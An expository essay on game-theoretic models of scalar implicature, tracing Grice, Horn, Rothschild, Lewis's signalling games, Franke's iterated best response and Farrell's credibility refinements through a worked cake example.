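# Game-Theoretic Accounts of Scalar Implicature and the Role of Literal Meaning

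## From "some" to "not all": the inference and the games used to study it

A scalar implicature is the inference that a stronger word does not apply, drawn because the speaker could have used it but chose a weaker one. In the standard example, people who hear that a colleague has read some of the reports usually conclude that she has not read all of them. Modern work on these inferences goes back to the British philosopher H. P. Grice, who argued in lectures at Harvard in 1967 that hearers work out much of what speakers mean by assuming that speakers are cooperating with them. If Grice was right, no special rule of language is needed to get from "some" to "not all", because hearers can draw the inference from that assumption.

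Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers a way to check this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Optimality-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to Implicature* describes Prashant Parikh's 1988 dissertation as the first systematic attempt to treat communication as strategic inference. Most of the sizeable literature that followed starts from sentences that already have a meaning. Explaining why the derivations need that starting point, and how to write it into a game, is harder than it looks.

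### Mary, Kay and the cake

In an example from the philosopher Daniel Rothschild, there was a small cake in the refrigerator last night. This morning Mary says to Kay, "I ate some of the cake last night", and Kay infers that Mary did not eat all of it. The example comes from a draft copied in a 2011 post on the blog The Grice Club, *Rothschild studied Grice at Oxford*. The finished article, *Game theory and scalar implicatures* (2013), appeared in *Philosophical Perspectives*.

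The literal meaning of a sentence is the set of situations in which it is true by the conventions of the language, before anyone reasons about why the speaker chose it. Mary's sentence is true if she ate one slice of the cake, and also if she ate all of it, because anyone who eats a whole cake eats some of it. Kay interprets the sentence more narrowly, to mean that Mary ate some of the cake and left some.

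The usual evidence that "not all" is an inference, and not part of the literal meaning of "some", is that Mary can take it back. She can say "I ate some of the cake, in fact all of it" without contradicting herself, but not "I ate some of the cake, in fact none of it". Matsumoto (1997), in *Scales, Implicatures, and In Fact, If Not, and Let Alone Constructions*, studies sentences of the first kind, such as "Rebecca ate some of the apples, in fact all". Van Tiel, in *Approaches to scalar inferences*, makes the same contrast, noting that a forecaster can follow "It is likely to rain" with "in fact, it is certain", but not with "in fact, it is impossible".

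However, cancellation is weaker evidence than it first seems, because, as Van Tiel points out, speakers can also cancel one reading of an ambiguous sentence. "Every student speaks two languages" may suggest that all the students share two particular languages, but the speaker can add that they do not all speak the same two. So a theorist who thinks that Mary's sentence has two grammatical structures, one containing a silent counterpart of "only", can also explain the cake case.

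Context can also keep the inference from arising. In the draft, Rothschild notes that scalar implicatures appear only where the difference between the possible situations matters to the hearer. If Kay has just discovered that the cake contained nuts and wants to know only whether Mary should see a doctor, Mary's "I ate some of it" no longer suggests that any is left.

### Grice's maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, distinguished what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of her words, from what she implicates. In the paper's opening example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and has not been to prison yet. The speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but the hearer will suspect that he is the sort of person who might end up there.

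Grice explained such cases through the Cooperative Principle, roughly that speakers should make the contribution that the shared purpose of the conversation calls for at that point. He divided the more specific rules under it, the maxims, into four groups, two of which matter for "some" and "all". Under the main maxim of Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs. Under Quality, they should try to be truthful, and in particular not assert what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. The other two groups, Relation and Manner, concern relevance and clarity.

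One of Grice's examples is similar to the cake case. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and one of them would like to visit a friend if it is not too far out of the way. Asked where the friend lives, the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The speaker knows that this is less information than the questioner needs. Since there is no reason to think she is being unhelpful, the likeliest explanation is that she does not know which town it is, so saying more would have broken Quality. The listener can infer this from her weak statement by assuming that she would have made a stronger one if she properly could.

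Grice counted an inference of this kind as a conversational implicature only if a hearer could in principle work it out by argument, even if in practice she simply grasps it. The argument has several inputs, and he listed the conventional meaning of the words first. Hearers start from the literal meaning and reason from there.

Grice also wanted to know why speakers should follow the maxims at all. One answer, which he thought dull but adequate at its own level, is that people do behave this way, having learned to as children. He hoped to show that following the maxims is also reasonable, and he drew parallels with cooperation that involves no talk: someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. For a time he thought of conversation as something like a contract, but quarrels and letters fitted the idea badly. He later proposed that anyone who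 cares about the central goals of conversation, such as giving and receiving information, must have an interest in exchanges that are worthwhile only if people broadly follow the maxims. "Whether any such conclusion can be reached, I am uncertain," he wrote. Much of the game-theoretic work on implicature is an attempt to settle this question for one narrow class of cases.

### Horn's scales

Grice never discussed a case exactly like the cake example, although he treated "or" very similarly. Rothschild credits the first systematic account to the linguist Laurence Horn, whose 1972 dissertation arranged words on scales of strength. Later lists, such as those from Horn (2021) in *Some reflections on scalar strength*, include <some, many, most, all> and <or, and>. In the central examples, entailment orders the words. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which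 the first is. "I ate three hot dogs" entails "I ate two hot dogs", so "three" sits above "two". "Tall" and "short" do not share a scale, since being tall does not entail being short, or the reverse. Van Tiel adds conditions that linguists commonly impose, for instance that the words belong to the same part of speech and are about equally complex.

Because the ordering depends on entailment, negating the sentence reverses it. "It is not certain to rain" often suggests that rain is likely, but "It is not likely to rain" does not normally suggest that rain is certain. Under "not", the sentence with the weaker word is the more informative one, so a speaker who chooses it has not passed over a more informative alternative.

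Scales also restrict the alternatives, meaning the other messages the speaker is taken to have chosen against. Without some restriction, reasoning from Quantity gives wrong inferences. In an earlier paper, which the same blog copied as The Grice Club's *More by D. Rothschild (All Souls, Oxon) on H. P. Grice* (2011), Rothschild considers the sentence "John passed some of the students". The speaker could have said "all of the students", and her choice suggests that she does not believe it. But "some but not all of the students" is also stronger than what she said, so by the same reasoning she does not believe that either, which is the wrong result. To avoid this, Rothschild supposes that speakers apply the maxims to a few choices that are vivid to them, as a cyclist consciously decides when to change gear but not how far to lean into a bend. The choice between "some" and "all" is vivid in this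 way, but the choice between "some" and "some but not all" usually is not.

### The textbook derivation

With these pieces in place, Kay can argue from what Mary said to "not all" as follows.

1. Mary said "I ate some of the cake."
2. She could have said "I ate all of the cake" instead. It is no longer, and Kay would like to know.
3. The "all" sentence entails the "some" sentence and the entailment does not run the other way, so the "all" sentence is the more informative of the two.
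4. Mary is following Quantity, so she would have used the more informative sentence unless another maxim stood in the way.
5. The maxim that could stand in the way is Quality. So Mary does not believe that she ate all of the cake.
6. Mary knows how much she ate. So she believes that she did not eat all of it.
7. Mary is in a position to be right about this, so she did not eat all of it.

Step 6 is a separate assumption, but it often goes unnoticed because people tend to know how much cake they have eaten. A visitor who has seen only half of the exam results may say "John passed some of the students" without knowing whether the rest passed. Her hearer can infer step 5, that she does not believe that all of them passed, but should infer nothing stronger. Van Tiel treats step 5 as a primary inference, which the hearer can strengthen only by taking the speaker to be competent on the point.

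### The gap in the derivation

Steps 3 and 4 rely on Quantity as a rule. Grice hoped to replace the rule with the speaker's interests, and at first this looks easy. Suppose Mary wants to share what she knows with Kay and will speak only once. If she ate the whole cake, "all" gives Kay more information than "some", so she says "all". If she ate only part of it, "all" would give Kay a false belief, so she says "some". Kay can follow this reasoning, so when she hears "some" she concludes that Mary ate only part of the cake.

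In the draft, Rothschild presents this argument and then rejects it. Mary wants Kay to end up with as much true information as possible. The entailment between the two sentences holds between their literal meanings, but Kay will read more than the literal meaning into Mary's words, which is the phenomenon under discussion. So the greater literal strength of "all" does not guarantee that it will convey more. Which sentence conveys more depends on how Kay will interpret each one.

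Suppose that Mary did eat the whole cake, and that Kay will certainly understand "all" correctly. There are three ways she might take "some":

| On hearing "some", Kay concludes that Mary ate | Mary's better sentence, if she ate everything |
|---|---|
| some, perhaps all | "all", since "some" leaves Kay in doubt |
| some but not all | "all", since "some" would mislead Kay |
| all of it | neither, since both give Kay the truth |

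If Kay takes "some" at face value, the argument from "some" to "not all" is valid, but it assumes that Kay does not draw the very inference it ends with. If Kay takes "some" to mean "some but not all", Mary has an excellent reason to say "all", but only because Kay already draws the inference we are trying to explain. The literal meaning of "some" also allows the odd-looking guess in the last row, that Mary finished the cake, since the sentence is true if she did. Kay might well guess this if she knew that Mary almost never leaves any. In that case Mary has no reason to prefer "all", so Kay has no basis for inferring "not all" from "some".

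Rothschild had made the same point more bluntly in the earlier paper, arguing that a rational speaker should not care whether she informs her hearer by assertion or by implicature. He adds that Grice's wording hides the difficulty, because "Make your contribution as informative as is required" could concern either what the speaker literally says or everything she gets across. On the first reading, the maxim is a rule about choosing sentences, but the wish to inform does not by itself justify it. On the second, it follows from that wish but no longer tells Mary which sentence to use.

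Rothschild argues that closing the gap requires taking the literal meanings and the convention of truthful assertion for granted, then showing that a speaker who believes the stronger sentence cannot convey more, by any means, with the weaker one. He thinks this can be shown in simple cases with two sentences and two states of mind. He concludes that in more complex cases, rationality does not predict that speakers will follow the maxim.

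### Signalling games

Mary's best sentence depends on how Kay will interpret it, and Kay's best interpretation depends on when Mary would use each sentence. The standard model of this mutual dependence is the signalling game. The philosopher David Lewis introduced it in *Convention* (1969) to explain how messages with no prior meaning could acquire one, and Michael Spence brought it into economics four years later.

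In a signalling game, the speaker has information that the hearer lacks, called the speaker's type. The cake case has two types, "some but not all" and "all". The prior gives the probability of each type before any message is sent; suppose it is 0.7 for "some but not all" and 0.3 for "all". The speaker learns her type and chooses a message from a fixed set, here *a* and *b*, whose meanings we set aside for now. The hearer sees the message but not the type, and then acts. Here the hearer, Kay, only has to understand the speaker, Mary, so her action is a guess at Mary's type. Both players receive 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise.

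Each of these choices represents part of Grice's picture. Both players receive the same payoffs because they are cooperating. The payoffs depend on Kay's guess, because the information matters to her, but not on which message Mary sends, which makes this a cheap talk game. Rothschild justifies leaving the message out of the payoffs on the grounds that one sentence takes about as much effort to utter as another. Both players know the structure of the game, know that the other knows it, and so on. In the earlier paper, Rothschild drops Kay's action, and both players' payoffs rise with Kay's credence, or degree of belief, in the truth about Mary.

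A pure strategy is a complete plan with no randomness in it. Mary has four: send *a* whatever her type, send *b* whatever her type, send *a* if "some but not all" and *b* if "all", or the reverse. Kay also has four, since she must settle on a guess for each message, and her guess cannot vary with Mary's type because she does not observe it. A mixed strategy leaves some of this to chance. The value of a pair of strategies is its expected utility,

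EU(S, R) = Σₜ P(t) × U(t, S(t), R(S(t))),

where P(t) is the prior probability of type t, S(t) is the message the speaker sends when she is of that type, and R(S(t)) is the hearer's response to it. If Mary sends *a* for "some but not all" and *b* for "all", and Kay guesses accordingly, they always succeed and the value is 1. If Mary sends *a* regardless while Kay keeps the same plan, Kay is right only when Mary left some cake, and the value falls to 0.7.

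A model like this covers one utterance and one interpretation and leaves out nearly everything else about the conversation. Rothschild sees no harm in that as long as the simplifications keep the structure of the problem. He worries more about how easy such models are to build. Game theory is so flexible that some game will generate almost any precisely described and vaguely reasonable behaviour, so a model that generates "not all" shows little on its own. He therefore asks whether the result survives small changes to the description of the situation, whether the players reason in a standard way, and whether the same reasoning applies to cases without language.

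### Nash equilibrium and perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Game theorists usually begin by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If U₁ and U₂ are the two players' expected payoffs, then (s₁, s₂) is a Nash equilibrium when U₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ U₁(s₁′, s₂) for every alternative strategy s₁′ of player 1, and U₂(s₁, s₂) ≥ U₂(s₁, s₂′) for every alternative strategy s₂′ of player 2.

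Suppose two friends want to meet but cannot reach each other. Each can go to the station or the café, and both get 1 if they pick the same place and 0 otherwise. Both going to the station is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to the café, because neither friend would do better by going elsewhere alone. The definition does not determine where a friend should go if they do not know where the other is heading.

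When players move in turn, some Nash equilibria rest on plans that no sensible player would carry out. In Rothschild's example, player 1 chooses L or R, and player 2 sees the choice and replies. After L, player 2 can choose *a*, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, or *b*, which gives them 1 and 2. After R, player 2 can choose *c*, which gives both 0, or *d*, which gives them 3 and 1. Suppose player 1 chooses L and player 2 plans to answer L with *b* and R with *c*. This is a Nash equilibrium because player 1 gets 1 and would get 0 by switching to R, while player 2 gets the highest payoff available after L. But it depends on player 2's threat to play *c* after R. If player 1 did choose R, player 2 would do better with *d*, and a player 1 who sees this will choose R and get 3.

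Perfect Bayesian equilibrium removes such plans by requiring every move to be the best one given the player's beliefs at that point, including moves the players never expect to make. These beliefs must come from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, wherever that rule applies. In a signalling game, each type of speaker must send a message that is best for her, given how the hearer will respond. The hearer must update the prior on the message, assuming the speaker is playing her equilibrium strategy, and then choose the best response given the resulting beliefs.

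The cake example illustrates both conditions. Suppose Mary sends *a* if she left some cake and tosses a coin to choose between *a* and *b* if she ate it all. Kay then receives *a* with probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, and by Bayes' rule her credence that Mary left some is 0.7/0.85, or about 0.82. If she receives *b*, she is certain that Mary ate everything. Kay should therefore guess "some but not all" after *a* and "all" after *b*. But Mary's strategy is not optimal, because if she ate everything, *a* leads Kay to the wrong guess and *b* to the right one. If Mary instead always sends *b* when she ate everything, the two strategies form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

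Bayes' rule cannot be applied to a message that the speaker's strategy never uses. If Mary plans to send *a* whatever happened to the cake, Kay gives *b* a probability of zero and cannot update on it. The definition then requires only that Kay's response to *b* be the best one for some belief about Mary that is consistent with having received it. This leaves Kay a good deal of freedom. The usual refinements of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, including a well-known one that the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps published in 1987, limit what she may believe after an unexpected message.

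## Games in which messages start with no meaning

The messages *a* and *b* in the cake game are labels with no prior meaning, and David Lewis deliberately designed signalling games that way. In *Convention*, he wanted to defend the common view that words mean what they do by convention. W. V. Quine had objected that conventions are agreements, but nobody ever agreed on the rules of English, and the first speakers would have needed a language to make the first agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's similar remark that we can hardly imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" resolving to call a cow a cow. To answer Quine, Lewis had to show how signals could come to mean something among people who start with no meanings. His policy, quoted in Jones's *Signs and Signalling* (1983), was to describe signalling in other terms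 and "leave meaning to look after itself".

Lewis began with coordination problems, situations in which people want their choices to fit together and more than one combination would do. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes. To resume, one person had to ring back while the other waited. It became the habit for the original caller to ring back, though it would have worked almost as well for the other person to do it. On Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity is a convention if everyone in the group conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. Past success gives people a reason to expect others to keep conforming, so the habit can last without anyone having negotiated it.

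### The lantern code

Signals fit this pattern. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) note in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that Lewis started from simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, take the story from Longfellow's poem about the American Revolution. The sexton of Boston's Old North Church knows how the British troops are coming, and Revere, who does not, must decide where to mount the defence. The sexton hangs one lantern in the belfry if they are coming by land and two if by sea. Revere prepares for a land attack if he sees one lantern and for a sea attack if he sees two.

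This is a game with two states, two messages and two acts, and the two men's plans form a Nash equilibrium. The opposite code, one if by sea and two if by land, is also an equilibrium, since it would have worked just as well if both men had used it. Lepore and Stone's payoff table includes only these two plans for each man. It leaves out plans in which the lanterns carry no information, such as hanging one whatever the British do.

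The cake game has the same structure, with Mary as the sexton and Kay as Revere. If the prior is still 0.7 for "some but not all" and 0.3 for "all", the pairs of pure strategies have these expected utilities for both players:

| Mary sends | Kay guesses "some but not all" after *a*, "all" after *b* | Kay guesses "all" after *a*, "some but not all" after *b* | Kay always guesses "some but not all" | Kay always guesses "all" |
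|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* if she left some, *b* if she ate it all | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| *b* if she left some, *a* if she ate it all | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| always *a* | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| always *b* | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Mary chooses the row and Kay the column, so a pair is a Nash equilibrium if no figure in the same column or row is higher. Four pairs are equilibria. The two with a value of 1 are mirror-image signalling systems, in which each type of Mary sends a different message and Kay responds correctly.

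The other two are pooling equilibria, in which Mary sends the same message whatever she ate and Kay always guesses "some but not all", the likelier type, so they succeed 70 per cent of the time. If Mary always sends *a*, she gains nothing by sending *b* when she has finished the cake, because Kay will guess "some but not all" anyway. Kay gains nothing by paying attention, because the message never varies. These are also perfect Bayesian equilibria, since Kay may believe that Mary probably left some even if she unexpectedly receives *b*.

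Mary can also toss a coin to choose between *a* and *b*, whatever she ate. Kay's credence that Mary left some stays at 0.7 after either message, so Kay makes the same guess each time, and Mary has no reason to stop tossing the coin. Game theorists call this babbling. The coin can have any bias, and pooling is the limiting case in which it always lands the same way.

With these numbers, Kay acts on the messages only in the two signalling systems. If she were at all more likely to guess "some but not all" after *a* than after *b*, Mary would always send *a* if she had left some cake and *b* if she had finished it, which would lead them directly to a signalling system.

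### When "all" conveys "not all"

Now let the labels *a* and *b* be the English words "some" and "all". The rest of the game stays the same, so either type of Mary can still say either word.

In one signalling system, Mary says "some" when she left some cake and "all" when she finished it, as an English speaker would. In the reverse system, she says "all" when she left some and "some" when she finished it. Kay, hearing "all", always correctly concludes that there is cake left. Franke (2009), in *Signal to Act*, calls this pattern "permuted meaning" and confirms that it is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium when the speaker may send any message at no cost. His version gives the two types equal probability, which adds two pooling equilibria in which the hearer always guesses "all", for a total of six equilibria among the sixteen pairs of pure strategies.

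Dropping equilibrium and assuming only that both players are rational, believe each other to be rational, and so on, does not help. Franke finds that with equal probabilities these assumptions exclude none of the sixteen strategy pairs, because every strategy is a best response to something the other player might reasonably do. With a prior of 0.7 they exclude only Kay's plan of always guessing "all", which does worse than always guessing "some but not all" whatever Mary does. Assuming that players choose the equilibrium with the highest payoff would eliminate pooling and babbling, but it would not decide between the two signalling systems, which both have a payoff of 1.

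This result suits Lewis, who held that words could have meant almost anything. Quine, in the book's foreword, remarks that "big" could have meant "small" for all we care. For Lewis, precedent explains why a community uses one signalling system and not its mirror image, and he went on to treat a whole language as a convention of this sort, one of speaking truthfully in it. But the result is a problem for a theorist who wants to derive "not all" from "some", because in half of the signalling systems "some" conveys "all" and "all" conveys "some but not all".

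### Meaning within an equilibrium

Once Mary and Kay have settled into a signalling system, their messages mean something in an obvious sense. On one definition, a message m means the set of types that send it, which is {t : S(t) = m} in an equilibrium where Mary's strategy is S. On another, m means Kay's response to it, R(m). In the permuted system, "all" means that Mary left some cake on the first definition, and something like "guess that I left some" on the second.

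The two definitions usually agree about as well as a statement agrees with the matching instruction. Lepore and Stone think this is too coarse for a theory of meaning, since one lantern could equally mean that the British are coming by land or that Revere should prepare for a land attack. They compare "There's a bug on your back!" with "Swat the bug!" People use both sentences on the same occasions and hope for the same response, but the sentences do not mean the same thing. Lewis's answer was that the two would have different meanings in a whole language, where the meaning of each sentence has to depend systematically on its parts.

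The definitions can also give different answers in the cake game. Suppose Mary says "some" with probability 0.6 if she left some cake and 0.4 if she finished it, and otherwise says "all". On hearing "some", Kay's credence that cake is left rises from 0.7 to 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78. On hearing "all", it falls to 0.28/0.46, or about 0.61. The words carry a little information about whether Mary left cake, but they don't affect what Kay does, because her best guess in both cases is that some is left. Mary therefore has no reason to change, and this is an equilibrium.

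On either definition, a message has meaning only relative to an equilibrium. In the draft on The Grice Club, Rothschild says that economists who study signalling games mostly use this notion of meaning, which they inherited from Lewis, and that it is inadequate for implicatures.

### Why an implicature needs a prior meaning

The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. In a game whose messages have no prior content, what a message means in an equilibrium is what the speaker uses it to convey there.
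2. An implicature is something a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of her sentence.
3. So a game can represent an implicature only if its messages have a literal meaning that can differ from what the speaker conveys.
4. By step 1, no message in such a game has a meaning that differs from what the speaker conveys.
5. So the game cannot represent an implicature.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is Grice's distinction between what is said and what is implicated. A critic could reject the definition but would then need another source of meaning for the messages, and in Lewis's game the only source is how the players use them.

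In the signalling system that resembles English, "some" means "some but not all". When Kay concludes that there is cake left, she is decoding a signal, as Revere does when he counts the lanterns. Players of this system could be speaking English, or a language just like it except that "some" literally rules out "all". *Gricean equilibria in a general signaling game* points out that an observer of the game alone could not tell which. The difference matters outside the game, where "I ate some of the cake, in fact all of it" would be a contradiction in the second language but not in English.

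With a prior of 0.7, no equilibrium gives the words their English literal meanings, with "some" coming from both types of Mary and "all" only from a Mary who finished the cake. If only a Mary who finished the cake ever says "all", Kay will believe it, while "some" will lead her to guess that cake is left. A Mary who finished it then does best to say "all" every time, so "some" comes from only one type. If Mary instead says "some" whatever she ate, both types use the word, but Kay learns nothing from it and Mary never says "all".

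Lepore and Stone reach nearly the same conclusion by a different argument. They think Lewis's theory of meaning leaves too little room for improvisation. A theory, they argue, must distinguish what an utterance means from everything the audience can infer from the fact that the speaker said it. A signalling game does not make this distinction, because the receiver learns from a signal only that the situation is one in which this speaker would send it. Their objection does not depend on the details of "some" and "all", which suggests that a more elaborate game of the same kind would face it too.

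### Two jobs for a prior meaning

Literal meanings that the players bring to the game could play two roles. They could select an equilibrium, because if "all" already means all, Mary and Kay have some reason to prefer the English-like system to its mirror image. They could also settle what counts as implied, namely whatever Mary's message conveys beyond its literal content. These roles are easy to confuse, but literal meanings can play either one without the other.

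The sexton and Revere need only a way to select one of the possible codes. If they agree on a code beforehand, one lantern both means and conveys that the British are coming by land. It conveys nothing beyond its meaning, so there is no implicature. A long enough history of successful signalling would establish the code without any agreement.

In Franke's version of the some/all case, the definition of a signalling game includes a function that assigns to each message the set of states in which it is true. "Some" is true in both states and "all" in only one. But the speaker can send false messages without penalty, so the function affects neither the available moves nor the payoffs, and all six equilibria remain. It does let an observer describe them differently. In the English-like system, "some" now conveys more than its literal meaning, and in the permuted system every use of "all" is false.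 But Mary and Kay have no more reason than before to play the first system rather than the second. Franke concludes that conventional meaning must play a part in how the players reason, as well as in how the theorist describes them.

### Starting from an old equilibrium

A defender of Lewis's approach can reply that people have used their words before in earlier conversations. Perhaps the literal meaning of "some" is the meaning it had in an earlier equilibrium, and an implicature is a rational departure from that equilibrium. Rothschild thinks this is the only way to use Lewis's notion of meaning in an account of implicature, and he sees some promise in it.

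However, the older equilibrium cannot belong to the cake game. No equilibrium with a prior of 0.7 gives both words their literal meanings, and by definition neither player gains by being the only one to depart from an equilibrium. The older convention would have to come from situations with different payoffs. Kay's worry about the nuts could be one such situation. If she wants to know only whether Mary ate any cake, Mary does well to say "none" if she ate none and "some" otherwise, even if she finished it. Enough exchanges like that could give "some" a meaning that covers both types, and Mary and Kay might then keep using that meaning in a conversation where the difference between the types matters.

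If so, the argument for a prior meaning still stands, because the literal meaning comes from outside the game in which the implicature arises. How rational players could use that meaning is still in dispute. Suppose Kay begins by expecting Mary to go on in the old way and say "some" however much cake she ate. Kay then notices that Mary would do better to say "all" if she had finished the cake, so she revises her expectation and takes "some" to mean that there is cake left. Rothschild objects that if Kay can work this out, she can also work out that Mary will not speak in the old way, and that it is irrational to begin deliberating from a prediction that the deliberation itself shows to be false.

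Several models of implicature do start from literal use and reason outward one step at a time. Franke, who developed one of them, accepts that his players are therefore only boundedly rational, and he treats literal meaning as the point where their attention naturally starts. Rothschild finds it strange that a model can represent literal meaning only by limiting the players' rationality. His objection is consistent with a fully rational Kay knowing what "some" has meant in the past. But Kay cannot predict from that knowledge alone how Mary will use the word this morning, because Mary can send any message without penalty and so can ignore its past meaning.

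## Ways of building literal meaning into a game

Theorists have tried to remove this freedom from Mary, or make it harmless, by limiting what she can say, fixing the point from which both players start reasoning, giving Kay a test for which messages to believe, or lowering Mary's payoff for sending false messages. All four approaches need to specify what the words mean. L(m) is the literal meaning of a message m, so L("some") contains both types of Mary and L("all") contains only the type who finished the cake.

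### The truth constraint

The most common method, which Franke finds in most earlier work on games and implicature, is to let speakers send only true messages. Under this truth constraint, a speaker of type t can send m only if t ∈ L(m), so a strategy S is allowed only if t ∈ L(S(t)) for every type t. Van Rooij (2008), in *Games and Quantity Implicatures*, treats the constraint as a version of Grice's maxim of Quality. He acknowledges that economists may find it unmotivated but says that linguists and philosophers do not dispute it.

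A Mary who left some cake can now say only "some", while a Mary who finished it can say "some" or "all". That leaves two of her four pure strategies, the English-like one and the one where she always says "some". It rules out the permuted system, in which a Mary with cake left says "all". Kay can understand "all" without strategic reasoning, because only one type can send it. Either type can send "some", so Kay has to work out which of them would. Anything she learns that way goes beyond L("some"), so it can be an implicature. In the draft on The Grice Club, Rothschild says the point of the constraint is that it leaves room for Kay's inference by not fully determining what Mary says.

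Franke has two main objections to the constraint. The first is that it does not leave the Gricean strategies as the only equilibrium, which Rothschild answers by solving the game with a different method. The second concerns what a game models. Franke points out that he can say whatever he likes to anyone. He may face social or even legal consequences, but the meanings of his words do not physically stop him.

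Rothschild replies that a game does not have to include every physically possible action. Mary could also answer Kay by singing, but a model of the cake case does not need a move for that. A game represents the possibilities that the players take seriously. If Mary and Kay both assume that people at breakfast tell the truth about cake, a game without lies describes their situation as they see it, even if the assumption is sometimes false.

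Rothschild gives much the same answer about lies and metaphor, both of which the constraint excludes. A speaker who says "I ate a mountain of cake" deceives nobody, but her sentence is literally false, so the constraint forbids it. He does not think this is a serious criticism, because players need not see every conversation as limited to literal truth, and Grice's own explanation of scalar implicatures already assumes that the speaker is being truthful.

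This seems right for the cake case, but two of Franke's examples show the limits of the defence. In the first, Saki asks how many of Riko's friends are Buddhists. Saki wants to know the truth, but Riko wants Saki to believe that only some of them are, whatever the real number. The truth constraint prevents Riko from lying, but if all of them are Buddhists, Riko can still answer "some of them", which misleads Saki if Saki draws the usual implicature.

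In the second example the players' interests coincide, yet a false message can still help them. There are three equally likely states, and the hearer should do one thing in the first and another in the second and third. The speaker has one message that is true in the first two states and one that is true only in the third. In the second state, her only true message leaves a literal-minded hearer with even odds between the two acts, while the false message leads him to the right one. Franke compares this to a white lie. The truth constraint would rule out the message that both players prefer here, so shared interests alone do not justify the constraint. It must also be reasonable for the players to ignore false messages, as it is when a true one serves them just as well.

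### Literal use as a starting point

In his own proposal, Franke leaves the moves and payoffs unchanged and puts L into the players' reasoning. He borrows the idea of a focal point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who have to meet in New York but cannot discuss where tend to choose an obvious place such as Grand Central Terminal. Schelling's focal point is where people expect to end up, whereas Franke's is only where they begin, and they can reason their way to something else.

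To show that such starting points matter, Franke describes an experiment by Ariel Rubinstein and colleagues. One player hides a prize behind one of four doors in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and the other guesses which door. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each door a quarter of the time. In the experiment, hiders chose the four doors 9, 36, 40 and 15 per cent of the time, and seekers chose them 13, 31, 45 and 11 per cent of the time. At those frequencies, seekers find the prize about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent in equilibrium. The labels and positions do not affect the payoffs, but they evidently affected the players' choices.

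Franke suggests that the literal meaning of a message attracts attention just as the odd label B does. In the cake case, players begin by imagining a partner who does not think strategically. A literal Mary picks at random among the true messages, so she says "some" if she left some cake, and "some" or "all" with equal probability if she finished it. A literal Kay believes whatever she hears. After "all" she guesses that Mary ate everything, and after "some" she keeps her credence of 0.7 that there is cake left. In the iterated best response (IBR) model, more sophisticated players then respond step by step to these literal partners.

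Lying remains possible here, because a player who has thought about her partner's literal behaviour may find that a false message serves her best. Gerhard Jäger adopts a similar default in the abstract of his talk *Pragmatic rationalizability*, where rational agents use signs literally as long as that is consistent with rationality. In *Meaning in Communication Games*, Blume (2022) also describes a reasoning process in the speaker's mind that draws on an existing language, but he uses it to pick out a set of equilibria and shows that every sender-receiver game has at least one such equilibrium.

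The door case is indirect evidence about words. It shows that features with no bearing on the payoffs can influence choices, but not that literal meaning is such a feature or that people start from it as Franke describes. Rothschild similarly argues that general evidence for step-by-step reasoning does not support any particular version of it.

### Credible messages

When the players' interests conflict, a hearer should not always take words at face value. In an example from Franke, a judge flips a coin that only Alice can see. Bob wins if he guesses how it landed, and Alice wins if he doesn't. Before he guesses, Alice can say "heads" or "tails". Bob should ignore her, but the truth constraint would force her to reveal the result. Now suppose the judge sometimes skips the coin flip and tells Alice that it is "cooperation time". Both players then win if Bob guesses this and lose if he doesn't.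 If Alice says that it is cooperation time, Bob should believe her, though he should still ignore anything she says about the coin. Franke concludes that the players, rather than the modeller, should decide which messages to believe.

Economists had already tried to state the test Bob is applying. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) consider a company, Rayco, that wants to put Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco thinks high and low ability are equally likely. The table gives Sally's payoff first and Rayco's second, for two versions of the game.

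| Sally's ability | Version 1, demanding job | Version 1, undemanding job | Version 2, demanding job | Version 2, undemanding job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

In version 1, Sally wants the job that suits her, so she wants Rayco to believe "My ability is high" if and only if it is true. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signalling, and Rayco can safely believe it. In version 2, the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability, so she would always say that her ability is high, and Rayco learns nothing from hearing it.

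Both versions also have a babbling equilibrium, in which Rayco ignores Sally and always gives her the undemanding job, because that job is worth 1.5 to the company on average and the demanding job only 0.5. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium absurd in version 1 when the two sides share a language. They argue that nobody listens to a job applicant while refusing to "presume that the words mean what they have always meant". People start from the usual meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Farrell and Rabin also assume that the shared language is rich enough for Sally to make any message understood, so that only disbelief can stop her from communicating.

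**Farrell's neologisms.** Joseph Farrell turned the test into a refinement of equilibrium in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993). He defines a neologism as a message that nobody sends in a given equilibrium but that the hearer would understand because it has a literal meaning. Lai and Lim (2018) state his condition as follows in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*. A neologism meaning "my type is in K" is credible if, were the hearer to believe it, every type in K would do strictly better than in the equilibrium and no type outside K would do better. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if it has no credible neologism.

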